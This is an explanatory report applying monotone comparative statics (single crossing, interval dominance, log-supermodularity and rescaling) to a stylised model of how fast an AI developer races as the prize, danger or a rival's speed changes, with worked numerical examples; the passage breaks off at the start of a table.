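# Single crossing, quasisupermodularity and interval dominance: when the direction of a developer's choice in an AI race is known

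## What problem do these conditions solve?

Monotone comparative statics is the branch of economic theory that studies which way a choice moves when circumstances change. A person, firm or government picks the best of several options, then something outside its control changes, and the theory gives conditions under which the new best option cannot be lower than the old one. Barthel and Sabarwal (2017), in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics*, give as typical questions whether a consumer buys more of a good when her wealth rises and whether a firm with a larger plant sells more in a given market. In a race to build advanced AI, a question of the same form is whether a developer goes faster when the prize for winning grows.

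A larger prize for winning an AI race has two opposing effects on how fast a developer chooses to go. It strengthens the motive to finish first, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams that skimp on safety precautions for that reason. But the winner collects the prize only if the race does not end in disaster, so a larger prize also gives a developer more to lose by hurrying. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly danger rises with speed and how much speed improves the odds of winning, and nobody has good measurements of either. These conditions are of interest because they can be used to determine the direction of the developer's choice without those measurements.

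A payoff, or objective, is the number that a developer is assumed to maximize. A parameter is anything that affects the payoff but that the developer does not choose, such as the prize, the danger or a rival's speed. The best choice is the option with the highest payoff at a given value of the parameter. Comparative statics compares the best choices at two values of the parameter and does not cover how the developer gets from one to the other. The best choice is monotone if it never decreases, or never increases, as the parameter rises.

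### A payoff for an AI race

Let x stand for a developer's speed, for instance the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. The payoff is

U(x) = S(x)[B + p(x)(W − B)] − C(x).

S(x) is the chance that no disaster occurs, and it falls as x rises. p(x) is the chance of winning if no disaster occurs, and it rises with x. W is the value of winning. B, the losing stake, is what the developer gets if a rival wins and no disaster occurs, since a company that comes second still has customers. C(x) is the separate cost of speed, such as a bill for chips, which the developer pays whatever happens. Disaster is worth 0. The square bracket is therefore the average value of the race if no disaster occurs, which is B plus a chance p(x) of the premium W − B.

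Two models come close to this form. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs choose how much computing power to put into research while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all of them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The translation of both models into the symbols above is this report's own.

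| Symbol | Gan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| x, speed | research share of compute, at most 95% | race or pause |
| S, chance of no disaster | falls with the summed hazard of all labs | 100% if the winner paused, 85% if the winner raced |
| p, chance of winning | depends on differences in arrival dates | depends on the capability gap and on who races |
| W, value of winning | enterprise value plus the prize | 1 plus the cost of catastrophe |
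| B, losing stake | enterprise value | W minus the winner's advantage |
| C, separate cost | none | none |

In the last column, a worse catastrophe appears as an equal increase in W and B. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win the value 1 and a catastrophe a negative value. Adding the same constant to every outcome does not change the ranking of the options, so we can raise the value of catastrophe to 0, which raises W and B by the same amount.

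Neither model fits exactly. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster depends on which state wins, whereas S(x) above does not. Gan discounts the future at 0.25 percent a month, which rewards speed. The assumption that S falls in x is also open to doubt, because part of the danger in Gan's model builds up with every month that a lab has a powerful system in use. If safety research added no knowledge over time, slower development would only lengthen that exposure, and S would rise with speed at every research share in his calibration.

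### Contest functions

A contest function turns the competitors' speeds into a chance of winning for each. Suppose there is one rival, with speed y. The ratio form is

p = x/(x + y),

and the logit form is

p = e^(kx)/(e^(kx) + e^(ky)),

where k sets how much a given lead counts. Under the ratio form only proportions matter. A developer at speed 2 beats a rival at speed 1 with probability 67 percent, but at 12 against 11 the figure is 52 percent. Under the logit form only the difference matters, and with k = 1 the probability is 73 percent in both cases.

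Gan uses the logit form, with arrival dates in place of speeds. In his calibration, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. At a sensitivity of zero the race is a lottery, and at a very high sensitivity the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Likewise, with the logistic function in Roussel and colleagues, the smallest advantage guarantees victory in the limit as technological uncertainty vanishes.

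Under the ratio form, each extra unit of speed adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. The logit form is S-shaped, so each extra unit adds more than the one before until the developer draws level with its rival, and less after that.

### The classical method

The traditional way to find the direction of choice is to differentiate. Take a developer whose speed runs from 0 to 1, with S(x) = 1 − x, B = 1, C = 0, a rival at speed 0.6 and the ratio contest (an example worked out here). Its payoff is

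U(x) = (1 − x)[1 + (W − 1)x/(x + 0.6)],

and the slope of that payoff is

U′(x) = 0.96(W − 1)/(x + 0.6)² − W.

At the top of the curve the slope is zero. Economists call this equation the first-order condition, and solving it gives the best speed:

x* = √(0.96(W − 1)/W) − 0.6.

When the prize W grows from 4 to 6, this developer's best speed rises from about 0.25 to about 0.29.

Few payoffs allow such a clean solution, but the direction does not require one. When W rises slightly, x* has to shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero. Write U_xW for the change in the slope as W rises, and U_xx for the change in the slope as x rises. Then

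dx*/dW = −U_xW/U_xx.

In the example at W = 4, U_xW = 1/3 and U_xx ≈ −9.4, so the best speed rises by about 0.035 per unit of W. If U_xx is negative, the sign of U_xW alone determines whether the best speed rises or falls with W.

The method requires smoothness, meaning that these slopes exist. It also requires an interior optimum, meaning a best speed strictly between the lowest and highest possible, because the slope need not be zero at either end. Finally, it requires concavity, meaning that the slope keeps falling as x rises, so that a point of zero slope is the only peak.

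### Why race payoffs often fail the test

The interior optimum is the assumption that fails most easily. At W = 1.5 the formula above gives a speed of −0.03, which is impossible, so the best speed is 0, and it stays at 0 until W passes 1.6. Something similar happens at the top of the range in Gan's model. When the prize makes up 25, 50 and 75 percent of the value at stake for the industry, his three labs settle at equilibrium research shares of 8, 50 and 95 percent, with every lab responding to the others. Safety work takes the remaining 5 percent of compute, so a larger prize cannot push research past 95 percent.

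Concavity fails if the example developer faces a logit contest with k = 20 instead of the ratio form. Extra speed then brings growing returns while the developer is behind, so the payoff has two peaks, one at speed 0 and another near 0.66. At W = 3.5, the payoff is 1.00 at speed 0 and 0.99 at the upper peak. At W = 3.6, the payoff at the upper peak is 1.02, so the best speed jumps from 0 to about 0.66, although the location of neither peak has moved noticeably. Differentiating at either peak would miss this jump.

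A first-order condition can even hold at a speed that gives a lab a lower payoff than any nearby speed. Gan considers a nine-month takeoff period, the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He sets the contest so that the first-order condition holds at a 50 percent research share, and finds a payoff minimum there. With its rivals at 50 percent, a lab would gain either by cutting its research to almost nothing or by raising it to the ceiling. At such a point U_xx is positive, so the formula for dx*/dW has the wrong sign. A larger prize would seem to slow the lab, when only the location of the payoff minimum has changed.

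This problem also arises outside AI. Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, study when to stop a project whose cash flow alternates between gains and losses. In the working-paper version, they point out that every switch from gains to losses is a local peak. A change in the discount rate does not change the dates of those peaks, but it can change which one is highest.

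The payoff is no longer smooth when the contest becomes winner-take-all. Suppose the example developer wins for certain if its speed x is at least 0.6 and loses otherwise. Its payoff is 1 − x below 0.6 and (1 − x)W from 0.6 up, with a jump at 0.6. The best speed is either 0, which gives a payoff of 1, or 0.6, which gives 0.4W, so the developer races if W exceeds 2.5.

| Value of winning, W | Best speed, ratio contest | Best speed, logit contest (k = 20) | Best speed, winner-take-all |
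|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The best speed never falls as W rises in any of the three columns, but the classical method can prove this only for the first column, and only when W is above 1.6.

When a choice has only two options, there is no derivative to take, and the analysis compares two payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. They argue that a binary choice reflects how governments decide, but this is debatable, and they suggest adding a middle option. For evenly matched states with low technological uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, their formula implies that a state facing a pausing rival should race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of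 a safe win, and pause if it is more (this report's calculation).

### Comparing sets of best choices

Jumps and multiple peaks lead to ties. At W = 2.5, the winner-take-all developer gets a payoff of 1 from either standing still or matching its rival, so its set of best choices is {0, 0.6}. The set is {0} just below that value and {0.6} just above it. To say that the best choice rises with W, we need a rule for when one set lies above another.

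The usual rule for comparing sets is the strong set order. A set H lies above a set L if, for any pair with one member from each set, the larger belongs to H and the smaller belongs to L. For L = {0, 0.6} and H = {0.6}, there are two pairs to check. In the pair 0 and 0.6, the larger is in H and the smaller is in L. In the pair 0.6 and 0.6, the two numbers are equal and 0.6 is in both sets. So {0.6} lies above {0, 0.6}, which in turn lies above {0}, and the developer's best choice rises with W even where 0 and 0.6 tie.

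The strong set order requires more than a rise in the smallest and largest best choices. Both rise when the set of best speeds changes from {0.1, 0.5} to {0.3, 0.7}, but taking 0.5 from the first set and 0.3 from the second breaks the rule, because 0.5 is not in the second set. The rule should exclude this case, since a developer might slow down from 0.5 to 0.3 because 0.5 is no longer a best choice. Under this order, a developer can slow down only between two speeds that are both best before and after the change, so it is indifferent between them throughout.

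The same order ranks a developer's sets of options. For example, a speed limit of 0.5 allows any speed from 0 to 0.5, and that range ranks below the range from 0 to 0.95. The framework therefore covers policies that change what a developer may choose, as well as changes in the prize.

### How the theory developed

Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions on the size of gains under which the best choices rise with a parameter that may affect both the payoff and the options. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition that uses only the ranking of options. It combines single crossing, under which a higher option that is better at a low value of the parameter remains better at a high one, with quasisupermodularity, which covers several choices made together. Barthel and Sabarwal note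 that the result holds for finite sets of options, payoffs with jumps and problems with several solutions.

Single crossing is necessary only if the direction must hold no matter which options are removed. Quah and Strulovici required it to hold only on every unbroken range of options, which led them to the weaker condition of interval dominance. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, show that a comparison of two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy, can do without quasisupermodularity in either if a suitable problem lies between them. The ordinal conditions are more general than differentiation but give only the sign of a response. In the developer example, differentiation also gives its size, 0.035 per unit of prize.

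## What is single crossing, and why does it fix the direction of choice?

The gain from going faster is the payoff at a higher speed minus the payoff at a lower one. A payoff has increasing differences if this gain never shrinks as the parameter rises, whichever two speeds we compare. Write U(x, t) for the payoff from speed x when the parameter is t. Increasing differences means that for every x′ > x and every t′ > t,

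U(x′, t′) − U(x, t′) ≥ U(x′, t) − U(x, t).

This is the condition on the size of gains that Topkis used, and with one choice variable it leads to his result in a single line. Suppose that speed a is best at t and that a lower speed b is best at the higher value t′. Then

0 ≤ U(a, t) − U(b, t) ≤ U(a, t′) − U(b, t′) ≤ 0.

The left inequality holds because a is best at t, the middle one follows from increasing differences, and the right one holds because b is best at t′. Every term is therefore zero, so the two speeds tie at both values of the parameter, as the strong set order requires.

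For smooth payoffs, Sarver (2023) shows in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* that increasing differences hold exactly when the slope of the payoff in x never falls as t rises, or equivalently when the slope in t never falls as x rises. In the race payoff, one more unit of prize adds S(x)p(x), the chance of a safe win, in which the developer wins and no disaster occurs. The payoff therefore has increasing differences in speed and the prize only if the chance of a safe win keeps rising with speed. For the developer in the ratio contest, that chance is (1 − x)x/(x + 0.6), which rises until a speed of about 0.38 and then falls, so increasing differences fail at higher speeds. This developer's best speed still never falls as the prize grows, which shows that increasing differences are sufficient for that result but not necessary.

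### Single crossing

Single crossing ignores the size of the gain and restricts only its sign. A payoff has the single crossing property if, for every x′ > x and every t′ > t, two statements hold:

- the weak half: if U(x′, t) ≥ U(x, t), then U(x′, t′) ≥ U(x, t′);
- the strict half: if U(x′, t) > U(x, t), then U(x′, t′) > U(x, t′).

The name comes from a graph of the gain from choosing the higher of two fixed speeds, with the parameter on the horizontal axis. The curve may cross zero only once, and only from below, although it may run along zero for a stretch. Sarver warns against the common mistake of confusing this condition with the number of times two payoff curves cross when plotted against speed.

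Increasing differences imply single crossing, because a gain that never shrinks cannot turn from positive to negative. But single crossing does not imply increasing differences. In an example worked out here, the same developer has a prize of W = 5 and can choose among three speeds. The parameter is the rival's speed, which rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Developer's speed | Payoff, rival at 0.1 | Payoff, rival at 0.3 |
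|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.93 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 2.80 | 2.10 |

When the rival speeds up, the developer's gain from raising its own speed from 0 to 0.2 falls from 1.93 to 1.08, and its gain from going from 0 to 0.3 falls from 1.80 to 1.10, so the payoffs don't have increasing differences. But both gains stay positive, and the gain from going from 0.2 to 0.3 rises from −0.13 to 0.02. No gain turns from positive to negative, so single crossing holds for these speeds, and the developer's best speed rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

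Single crossing depends only on rankings, so it survives any rescaling of the payoff that preserves them. It can also compare two decision-makers without any parameter. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) defines it as a relation between preferences, in which one preference dominates another if it favours the larger of two options whenever the other does. The two preferences could belong to a lab's chief executive and its head of safety. The paper also considers an analyst who knows only that a decision-maker's preference lies in a given set, which is close to the position of anyone who studies AI labs from outside and cannot observe their payoffs. When the set of preferences rises, the set of options that might be best rises too, in a weaker sense than the strong set order.

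### The theorem and its proof

By the one-dimensional case of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, if the payoff has the single crossing property, the set of best choices never falls, in the strong set order, as the parameter rises. Unlike the classical method, the theorem does not require smoothness, an interior optimum or concavity, and the options may be any set of numbers. It does not guarantee that a best choice exists.

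Sarver's proof takes two steps. Let a be any best speed at t and b any best speed at t′, where t′ > t. If a ≤ b, there is nothing to prove, because the larger is already best at t′ and the smaller at t. If a > b, the strong set order requires that a also be best at t′ and that b also be best at t.

First, a is best at t, so U(a, t) ≥ U(b, t). By the weak half of single crossing, U(a, t′) ≥ U(b, t′). Since b is best at t′ and a does at least as well there, a is also best at t′.

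Second, suppose that b is not best at t. Then U(a, t) > U(b, t), and by the strict half U(a, t′) > U(b, t′). This contradicts b being best at t′, so b is best at t, which completes the proof.

The weak and strict halves of the definition rule out different failures. Suppose a slow and a fast speed tie at the low value of the parameter, and the slow one is strictly better at the high value. This violates only the weak half, and the set of best choices changes from {slow, fast} to {slow}. Suppose instead that the fast speed is strictly better at the low value, and the two tie at the high value. This violates only the strict half, and the set changes from {fast} to {slow, fast}. In both cases the developer may slow down when the parameter rises, even though it is not indifferent at both values.

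### In what sense is single crossing necessary?

If the developer with W = 5 can instead choose any speed from 0 to 1, its best speed rises from about 0.20 to about 0.26 when the rival's speed rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Yet single crossing fails on this wider menu, because the gain from moving from a speed of 0 to 0.75 turns from positive to negative. A speed of 0.75 gives a payoff of 1.13 against the slower rival and 0.96 against the faster one, while a speed of 0 gives 1 against either.

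This violation has no effect while speeds near 0.2 are available, because neither 0 nor 0.75 is ever best. But if the developer can choose only 0 or 0.75, the faster rival makes it stop. A developer could face only these two options if its project requires one large computing cluster that it either builds or does not.

The argument works for any violation of single crossing. If the weak half fails for some pair, the higher speed is at least as good at t and worse at t′, so on a menu of just those two speeds the best set loses the higher one. If the strict half fails, the higher speed is the only best choice at t, but the lower one is at least as good at t′, so it becomes a best choice too. Either way, the best set fails to rise in the strong set order. So single crossing is exactly the condition under which the best choice never falls on any menu. Sarver's version needs only menus of two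 options. If the direction holds on all of these, single crossing follows, and then the direction holds on every other menu.

Quah and Strulovici point out that single crossing is no longer necessary when the menu is fixed or can change only in certain ways. Its importance therefore depends on what might restrict the developer. A speed limit leaves an unbroken range of speeds, for which interval dominance is enough. A rule or technical constraint that removes the middle of the range can make a previously harmless violation of single crossing matter. Amir and Rietzke found a weaker condition for comparing two situations, but it does not help here because it reduces to single crossing when there is only one choice variable.

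### A test on marginal payoffs

For a smooth payoff, the marginal payoff, which is the slope of the payoff as speed rises, offers a shortcut to checking every pair of speeds. If single crossing holds, then at any given speed the marginal payoff can change sign only from negative to positive as the parameter rises. Otherwise some small increase in speed would raise the payoff at a low value of the parameter and lower it at a higher one.

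The test can therefore refute single crossing quickly. With W = 5, the developer's marginal payoff at a speed of 0.27 falls from 0.07 to −0.04 when the rival speeds up from 0.6 to 1. Single crossing therefore fails between rival speeds of 0.6 and 1, although the three-speed menu passed between 0.1 and 0.3.

Passing the test settles the direction if the payoff has a single peak and the available choices form an unbroken range. The marginal payoff is then positive below the peak and negative above it, and raising the parameter can only extend the stretch where it is positive, so the peak cannot move down. With several peaks, the payoff can pass the test and the best choice can still fall. Suppose speeds of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give payoffs of 1, 2, 1 and 3 at the low value of the parameter and 1, 2, 1 and 1.5 at the high value, with straight lines in between. Every slope keeps its sign, so the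 payoff passes the test, yet the best speed falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

Even with a single peak, the test does not establish single crossing for every pair of speeds. For example, take the developer who can choose between 0 and 0.75. As the rival's speed rises from 0.1 to 0.3, this developer's marginal payoff does not turn from positive to negative at any of its own speeds, but its gain from choosing 0.75 over 0 does. That gain adds up all the marginal payoffs between the two speeds, and a sum of functions that each cross zero once may cross it more than once, as Quah and Strulovici note in *Aggregating the single crossing property*.

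A stronger comparison of slopes avoids both problems. Suppose there is one positive number α such that, at every speed, the marginal payoff at t′ is at least α times the marginal payoff at t. If we add up the marginal payoffs over any range of speeds, the gain at t′ is at least α times the gain at t. A positive gain at t therefore stays positive at t′, so single crossing holds. Increasing differences are the case α = 1.

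This works for the developer in the ratio contest when the parameter is the prize (a derivation worked out here). Its marginal payoff, divided by W, is

0.96(1 − 1/W)/(x + 0.6)² − 1,

which rises with W at every speed. When the prize grows from W to W′, the comparison therefore holds with α = W′/W, for example α = 1.5 when the prize grows from 4 to 6. Single crossing holds over the whole range of speeds, including those above 0.38 where increasing differences fail. So this developer will not slow down as the prize grows, whichever speeds a regulator removes from the menu.

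### "Does not fall" and "rises"

The theorem rules out a fall in speed but does not guarantee a rise. For example, the developer in the ratio contest keeps the same speed for every prize up to 1.6. A developer may still switch to a slower speed if both speeds are optimal before and after the change.

To exclude this last case, we need strict single crossing, which requires that whenever the higher of two speeds is at least as good at t, it is strictly better at t′. Strictly increasing differences, under which the gain from a higher speed always grows with t, are sufficient for it. Under strict single crossing, every best speed at the higher value t′ is at least as high as every best speed at t, a property usually called *monotone selection*. To see why, suppose a is best at t and a lower speed b is best at t′. Then a is at least as good as b at t, so it is strictly better at t′, which contradicts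 b being best there. *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* (2023) describes monotone selection as hard to achieve for individual choices and virtually impossible for the equilibria of games.

Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) gives a weaker and a stronger variant of the conditions. The weaker one guarantees at least one way of picking a best choice at each value of the parameter so that the choice never falls as the parameter rises, which is enough when the best choice is unique. The stronger one guarantees this for every way of picking. Che, Kim and Kojima's *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2026) uses a weak set order to compare sets of equilibria. In this order, the upper set must contain something at least as high as each member of the lower set, and the lower set must contain something at least as low as each member of the upper set. The change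 from {0.1, 0.5} to {0.3, 0.7} is a rise in the weak set order, though not in the strong set order.

Even strict single crossing does not guarantee that the best choice moves. It holds in the winner-take-all race, yet the best speed there stays at 0.60 as the prize grows from 3 to 6, because going faster than the rival adds danger but no further chance of winning. To prove a strict rise, Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, go back to first-order conditions and impose a stronger version of single crossing on the slopes. In the ratio contest, for example, the best speed at W = 4 is about 0.25, and the marginal payoff there is zero. A slightly larger prize makes the marginal payoff at 0.25 positive, so 0.25 is no longer best. The best speed cannot fall, so it must rise. This argument needs a smooth payoff and, in its simplest form, a best speed away from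 both ends of the range, two assumptions that single crossing had made unnecessary.

Neither version gives the size of the change. Both the ratio contest and the steep logit contest have single crossing in the prize. In the ratio contest, raising the prize from 4 to 6 increases the best speed by about 0.05, while in the logit contest, raising it from 3.5 to 3.6 moves the best speed from 0 to about 0.66. A government that knew only that single crossing held could predict that a subsidy for winning would not slow the race, but not whether the effect would be negligible or large.

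### When nobody has ranked the options

So far the options have been speeds, which come in an obvious order, but a lab's real options often don't. For example, it might publish its model's weights (the numbers that define the trained system), keep the model closed and test it for longer, or join a shared project with its rivals. It is unclear which of these is "faster" or "safer". In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) ask when options can be ordered so that choice is monotone.

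Their condition is that, for every pair of options, the difference in payoff changes sign at most once, in either direction, as the parameter rises. If no two options have identical payoffs at every value of the parameter, this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be an order under which the best choice from any menu never falls as the parameter rises. In this order, one option ranks above another if its payoff advantage turns from negative to positive as the parameter rises. The only unranked pairs are those in which one option is always better, and they cause no difficulty because the worse option is never chosen when the other is available.

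Invented payoffs for the three options illustrate the result, with the level of danger as the parameter.

| Option | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Stay closed and test longer | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Join a shared project | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As danger rises, the advantage of staying closed over publishing goes from −1 to 1 to 2, so staying closed ranks above publishing. By the same comparison, the shared project ranks above both, and the lab moves up this order one step at a time as danger rises. Suppose instead that publishing is worth 5 at high danger, perhaps because outside researchers would find faults that the lab had missed. The advantage of staying closed is then −1, 1 and −2. A lab with only those two options would publish, then stay closed, then publish again, and that sequence is not monotone under either ranking of the two.

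Kartik and colleagues also show that, under their condition, the parameter values at which any given option is best form an unbroken interval. Kartik and Kleiner (2025) describe single crossing as roughly equivalent to this property. An outside observer can check for violations without knowing how the options are ordered. If a lab adopts a policy, abandons it and later returns to it as danger steadily rises, with the same options available throughout, then its payoff does not satisfy the condition, ties aside.

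The result is especially useful when each option is a gamble. Kartik and colleagues give the example of education, where a higher level may raise both the average and the spread of wages, so no standard order ranks the possible outcomes. Speed in an AI race is similar, because it can raise both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster. Let q be an option's chance of a safe win and r the chance that a rival wins without a disaster. The expected payoff is Wq + Br, so the difference between any two options is linear in W and changes sign at most once as W rises. Kartik and colleagues note that payoffs of this linear form meet their condition for any set of gambles.

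So the options on any menu can be ordered so that a larger prize never lowers the choice. For this payoff, with B held fixed, the options are ordered by the chance of a safe win (worked out here). A larger prize never moves the developer to an option with a smaller chance of winning safely, but the new option may be faster or slower than the old one. For the developer in the ratio contest, the chance of a safe win is highest at a speed of about 0.38. Its best speed approaches that value as the prize grows, and no prize makes it go faster than that.

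## Why do these conditions survive a rescaling of payoffs?

A rescaling replaces every payoff with another number so that a higher payoff always becomes a higher number. Converting dollars into euros is one example, and taking the square root of positive payoffs is another. Let g be the function that does the replacing, and let it depend on the parameter too, so that the new payoff is g(U(x, t), t). If g is strictly increasing in the payoff at each t, then for any two speeds x′ > x,

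g(U(x′, t), t) ≥ g(U(x, t), t) exactly when U(x′, t) ≥ U(x, t),

and the same is true with > in place of ≥. The definition of single crossing contains only comparisons of this kind, so it holds for the new payoff exactly when it holds for the old one.

The function g may change with the parameter because single crossing only compares payoffs at the same value of t. An analyst could measure payoffs in dollars when the prize is small and as a share of national income when it is large, without changing the direction of the developer's choice. Sarver compares this to consumer theory, where what a consumer buys depends on her indifference curves, not on the numbers attached to them.

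The rescaling must be strictly increasing. Rounding payoffs to whole numbers fails this condition, because 2.93 and 2.80 both become 3 and a preference turns into a tie. The rescaling also must not depend on the choice, as Sarver warns. For example, the developer with a prize of 5 and a rival at speed 0.3 has a payoff of 2.08 at speed 0.2 and 2.10 at speed 0.3. Dividing each payoff by the speed gives 10.4 and 7.0, which wrongly makes the slower speed look better.

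Interval dominance and quasisupermodularity also survive rescaling because each comparison of payoffs they involve is made at a single value of the parameter. Interval dominance requires single crossing only where the higher speed is at least as good, at t, as every speed in between, and this extra condition compares payoffs only at t. With two choices, such as speed and spending on safety, quasisupermodularity requires that, with the parameter held fixed, if raising one increases the payoff when the other is low, raising it also increases the payoff when the other is high.

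### Increasing differences depend on the scale

Increasing differences compare the size of a gain at t with its size at t′, and a rescaling can change both sizes. Suppose a slow and a fast speed give payoffs of 1 and 4 when the prize is small, and 9 and 16 when it is large. The gain from the fast speed grows from 3 to 7, so increasing differences hold. If we take natural logarithms of these payoffs, the gain shrinks from 1.39 to 0.58, and increasing differences fail. The developer prefers the fast speed at both prizes on both scales.

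A rescaling can also create increasing differences where there were none. The developer with three speeds in the previous section had single crossing without increasing differences, because its gain from raising its speed from 0 to 0.2 fell from 1.93 to 1.08 when its rival sped up. If we double every payoff against the faster rival, that gain instead rises from 1.93 to 2.16. The gain from going from 0 to 0.3 rises from 1.80 to 2.20, and the gain from going from 0.2 to 0.3 rises from −0.13 to 0.04. The payoffs now have increasing differences, although the doubling has not changed which speed the developer prefers at either of its rival's speeds.

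Economists therefore call increasing differences a cardinal condition and single crossing an ordinal one. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, make the same distinction for several choices made together, where supermodularity is cardinal and quasisupermodularity is ordinal. Lecture slides from MIT explain the difference with two activities. The cardinal condition requires that doing one never makes the other less profitable, while the ordinal condition requires only that doing one never turns the other from profitable to unprofitable.

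One way to establish that a payoff has single crossing is to find a permitted rescaling of it that has increasing differences. Sarver points out that this test is sufficient but not necessary, so the payoff may still have single crossing if a particular rescaling does not have increasing differences.

### Log-supermodularity

When a payoff is positive and consists of several factors multiplied together, the most useful rescaling is usually the logarithm, because it turns the product into a sum of separate terms. A payoff is log-supermodular if its logarithm has increasing differences. In terms of the payoff itself, this means that for x′ > x and t′ > t,

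U(x′, t′)/U(x, t′) ≥ U(x′, t)/U(x, t).

The ratio of the payoff from going faster to the payoff from going slower never falls as the parameter rises. Single crossing follows, because if this ratio is at least 1 at t, it is also at least 1 at any higher t′.

In Sarver's example, a monopolist sets a price, and demand falls by α percent for each 1 percent increase in that price. Its profit is the quantity sold times the margin over unit cost, which has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in the price and α. In the logarithm of profit, however, α appears only in the term −α log(price), so the change in log profit from raising the price gets smaller or more negative as α rises. Since the same price maximizes profit and its logarithm, the best price never rises with α. With a unit cost of 1, it falls from 2 to 1.5 when α rises from 2 to 3.

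An auction is closer to an AI race, because the payoff includes a chance of winning that the analyst may not know. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare consider a bidder who wins with probability F(b) if she bids b, and who gets nothing if she loses. Her expected payoff is her payoff from winning times F(b), and its logarithm is

log(payoff from winning) + log F(b).

The second term does not contain her valuation of the object, so it has no effect on whether the differences are increasing. If the payoff from winning is log-supermodular in her bid and her valuation, she never bids less when she values the object more, whatever F is. The payoff v − b, her valuation minus her bid, satisfies this condition. For example, if F(b) = b for bids between 0 and 1, her best bid is half her valuation.

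Taking logarithms requires positive payoffs, but this is often a minor restriction. Sarver, for example, leaves out prices at or below the monopolist's cost, since none of them can be best when a profitable price exists.

### A race in which the prize has no effect

The same method settles one version of the AI race completely. Suppose that the losing stake B and the separate cost C are both zero. The payoff is then

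U(x) = S(x)p(x)W,

the chance of a safe win times the prize. Let the rival's speed be 1, so that p(x) = x/(x + 1), and let S(x) = 1 − x, as in the earlier examples.

As the previous section showed, increasing differences in speed and the prize require the chance of a safe win, S(x)p(x), to keep rising with speed. Here that chance stops rising at the best speed, so the cardinal test changes sign there and does not show which way the best speed moves when the prize changes.

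The logarithm of the payoff is

log S(x) + log p(x) + log W.

W is now in a separate term, so the proportional gain from one speed over another does not depend on it. Dividing the payoff by W shows this more directly, because only S(x)p(x) remains. This rescaling is permitted because W is a parameter.

| Change of speed | Gain at W = 10 | Gain at W = 100 | Payoff ratio at either prize |
|---|---|---|---|
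| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.38 | 3.81 | 1.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.21 | −2.14 | 0.88 |

The second row violates increasing differences, because the loss from going too fast grows tenfold with the prize. But neither gain changes sign. Single crossing holds as W rises, and it also holds as W falls, so the best speed can neither fall nor rise. In this example, it satisfies

x² + 2x − 1 = 0,

which gives x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for every W (worked out here). The chance of a safe win at that speed is about 17 percent.

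In this race, the two opposing effects of a larger prize cancel exactly. At a speed of 0.41, an extra 0.01 of speed raises p by about 1.7 percent and lowers S by about 1.7 percent. Doubling the prize changes neither percentage. The same is true for any other S and p, although the best speed would be different. A government that doubled the prize with a subsidy, or halved it with a tax on the winner's profits, would not change the developer's speed.

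Setting B to zero is a strong assumption. Disaster is also worth 0, so the developer must regard a safe victory by its rival as being as bad as a disaster. Investors in a start-up that would go bankrupt if it came second might see it that way, if they cared only about their money. In both Gan's model and Roussel and colleagues' model, losing safely is worth more than disaster, so B is positive and a larger prize can change the best speed.

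The prize can also matter when B is zero if part of the payoff from winning depends on speed. Suppose a government charges the winner a levy of τ for each unit of speed, so that the payoff is S(x)p(x)(W − τx). This has the same form as the auction, with S(x)p(x) in place of F. The term log(W − τx) has increasing differences in speed and the prize and decreasing differences in speed and the levy. A larger prize therefore never slows the developer and a larger levy never speeds it up, whatever S and p are, as long as W exceeds τ (this result is also derived here). With the functions above and a levy of 2, the best speed is 0.35 at a prize of 4 and 0.38 at a prize of 8. The argument requires the levy to be due only after a safe win. A levy due in every case would be subtracted from the product, and taking the logarithm would no longer separate the terms.

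A payoff can stop being log-supermodular when we add a constant to it. If we add 1 to every payoff in the race without a levy, the ranking of speeds does not change, and the best speed is still 0.41. But the ratio of the payoff at 0.6 to the payoff at 0.4 now falls from 0.92 at a prize of 10 to 0.88 at a prize of 100, so the payoff is no longer log-supermodular. Where we set zero affects the test but not the speed the developer chooses, so it is worth trying more than one zero.

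### Rescaling the outcomes inside an expectation

The payoff in these races is an expected payoff, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. So far, we have rescaled this average as a whole. Rescaling the values before averaging them can change which speed is best.

Take the same S and p, with a prize of W = 9 and a losing stake of B = 1. The payoff is

U(x) = (1 − x)[1 + 8x/(x + 1)],

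and the best speed is 1/3. If we take the square root of this whole expression, the best speed is still 1/3. If we instead take the square root of each outcome, a safe win is worth 3, a rival's safe win is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. The expected payoff becomes

(1 − x)[1 + 2x/(x + 1)],

and its best speed is about 0.15.

| Speed | Safe win | Rival wins safely | Disaster | Expected payoff | Square root of expected payoff | Expected square root of outcomes |
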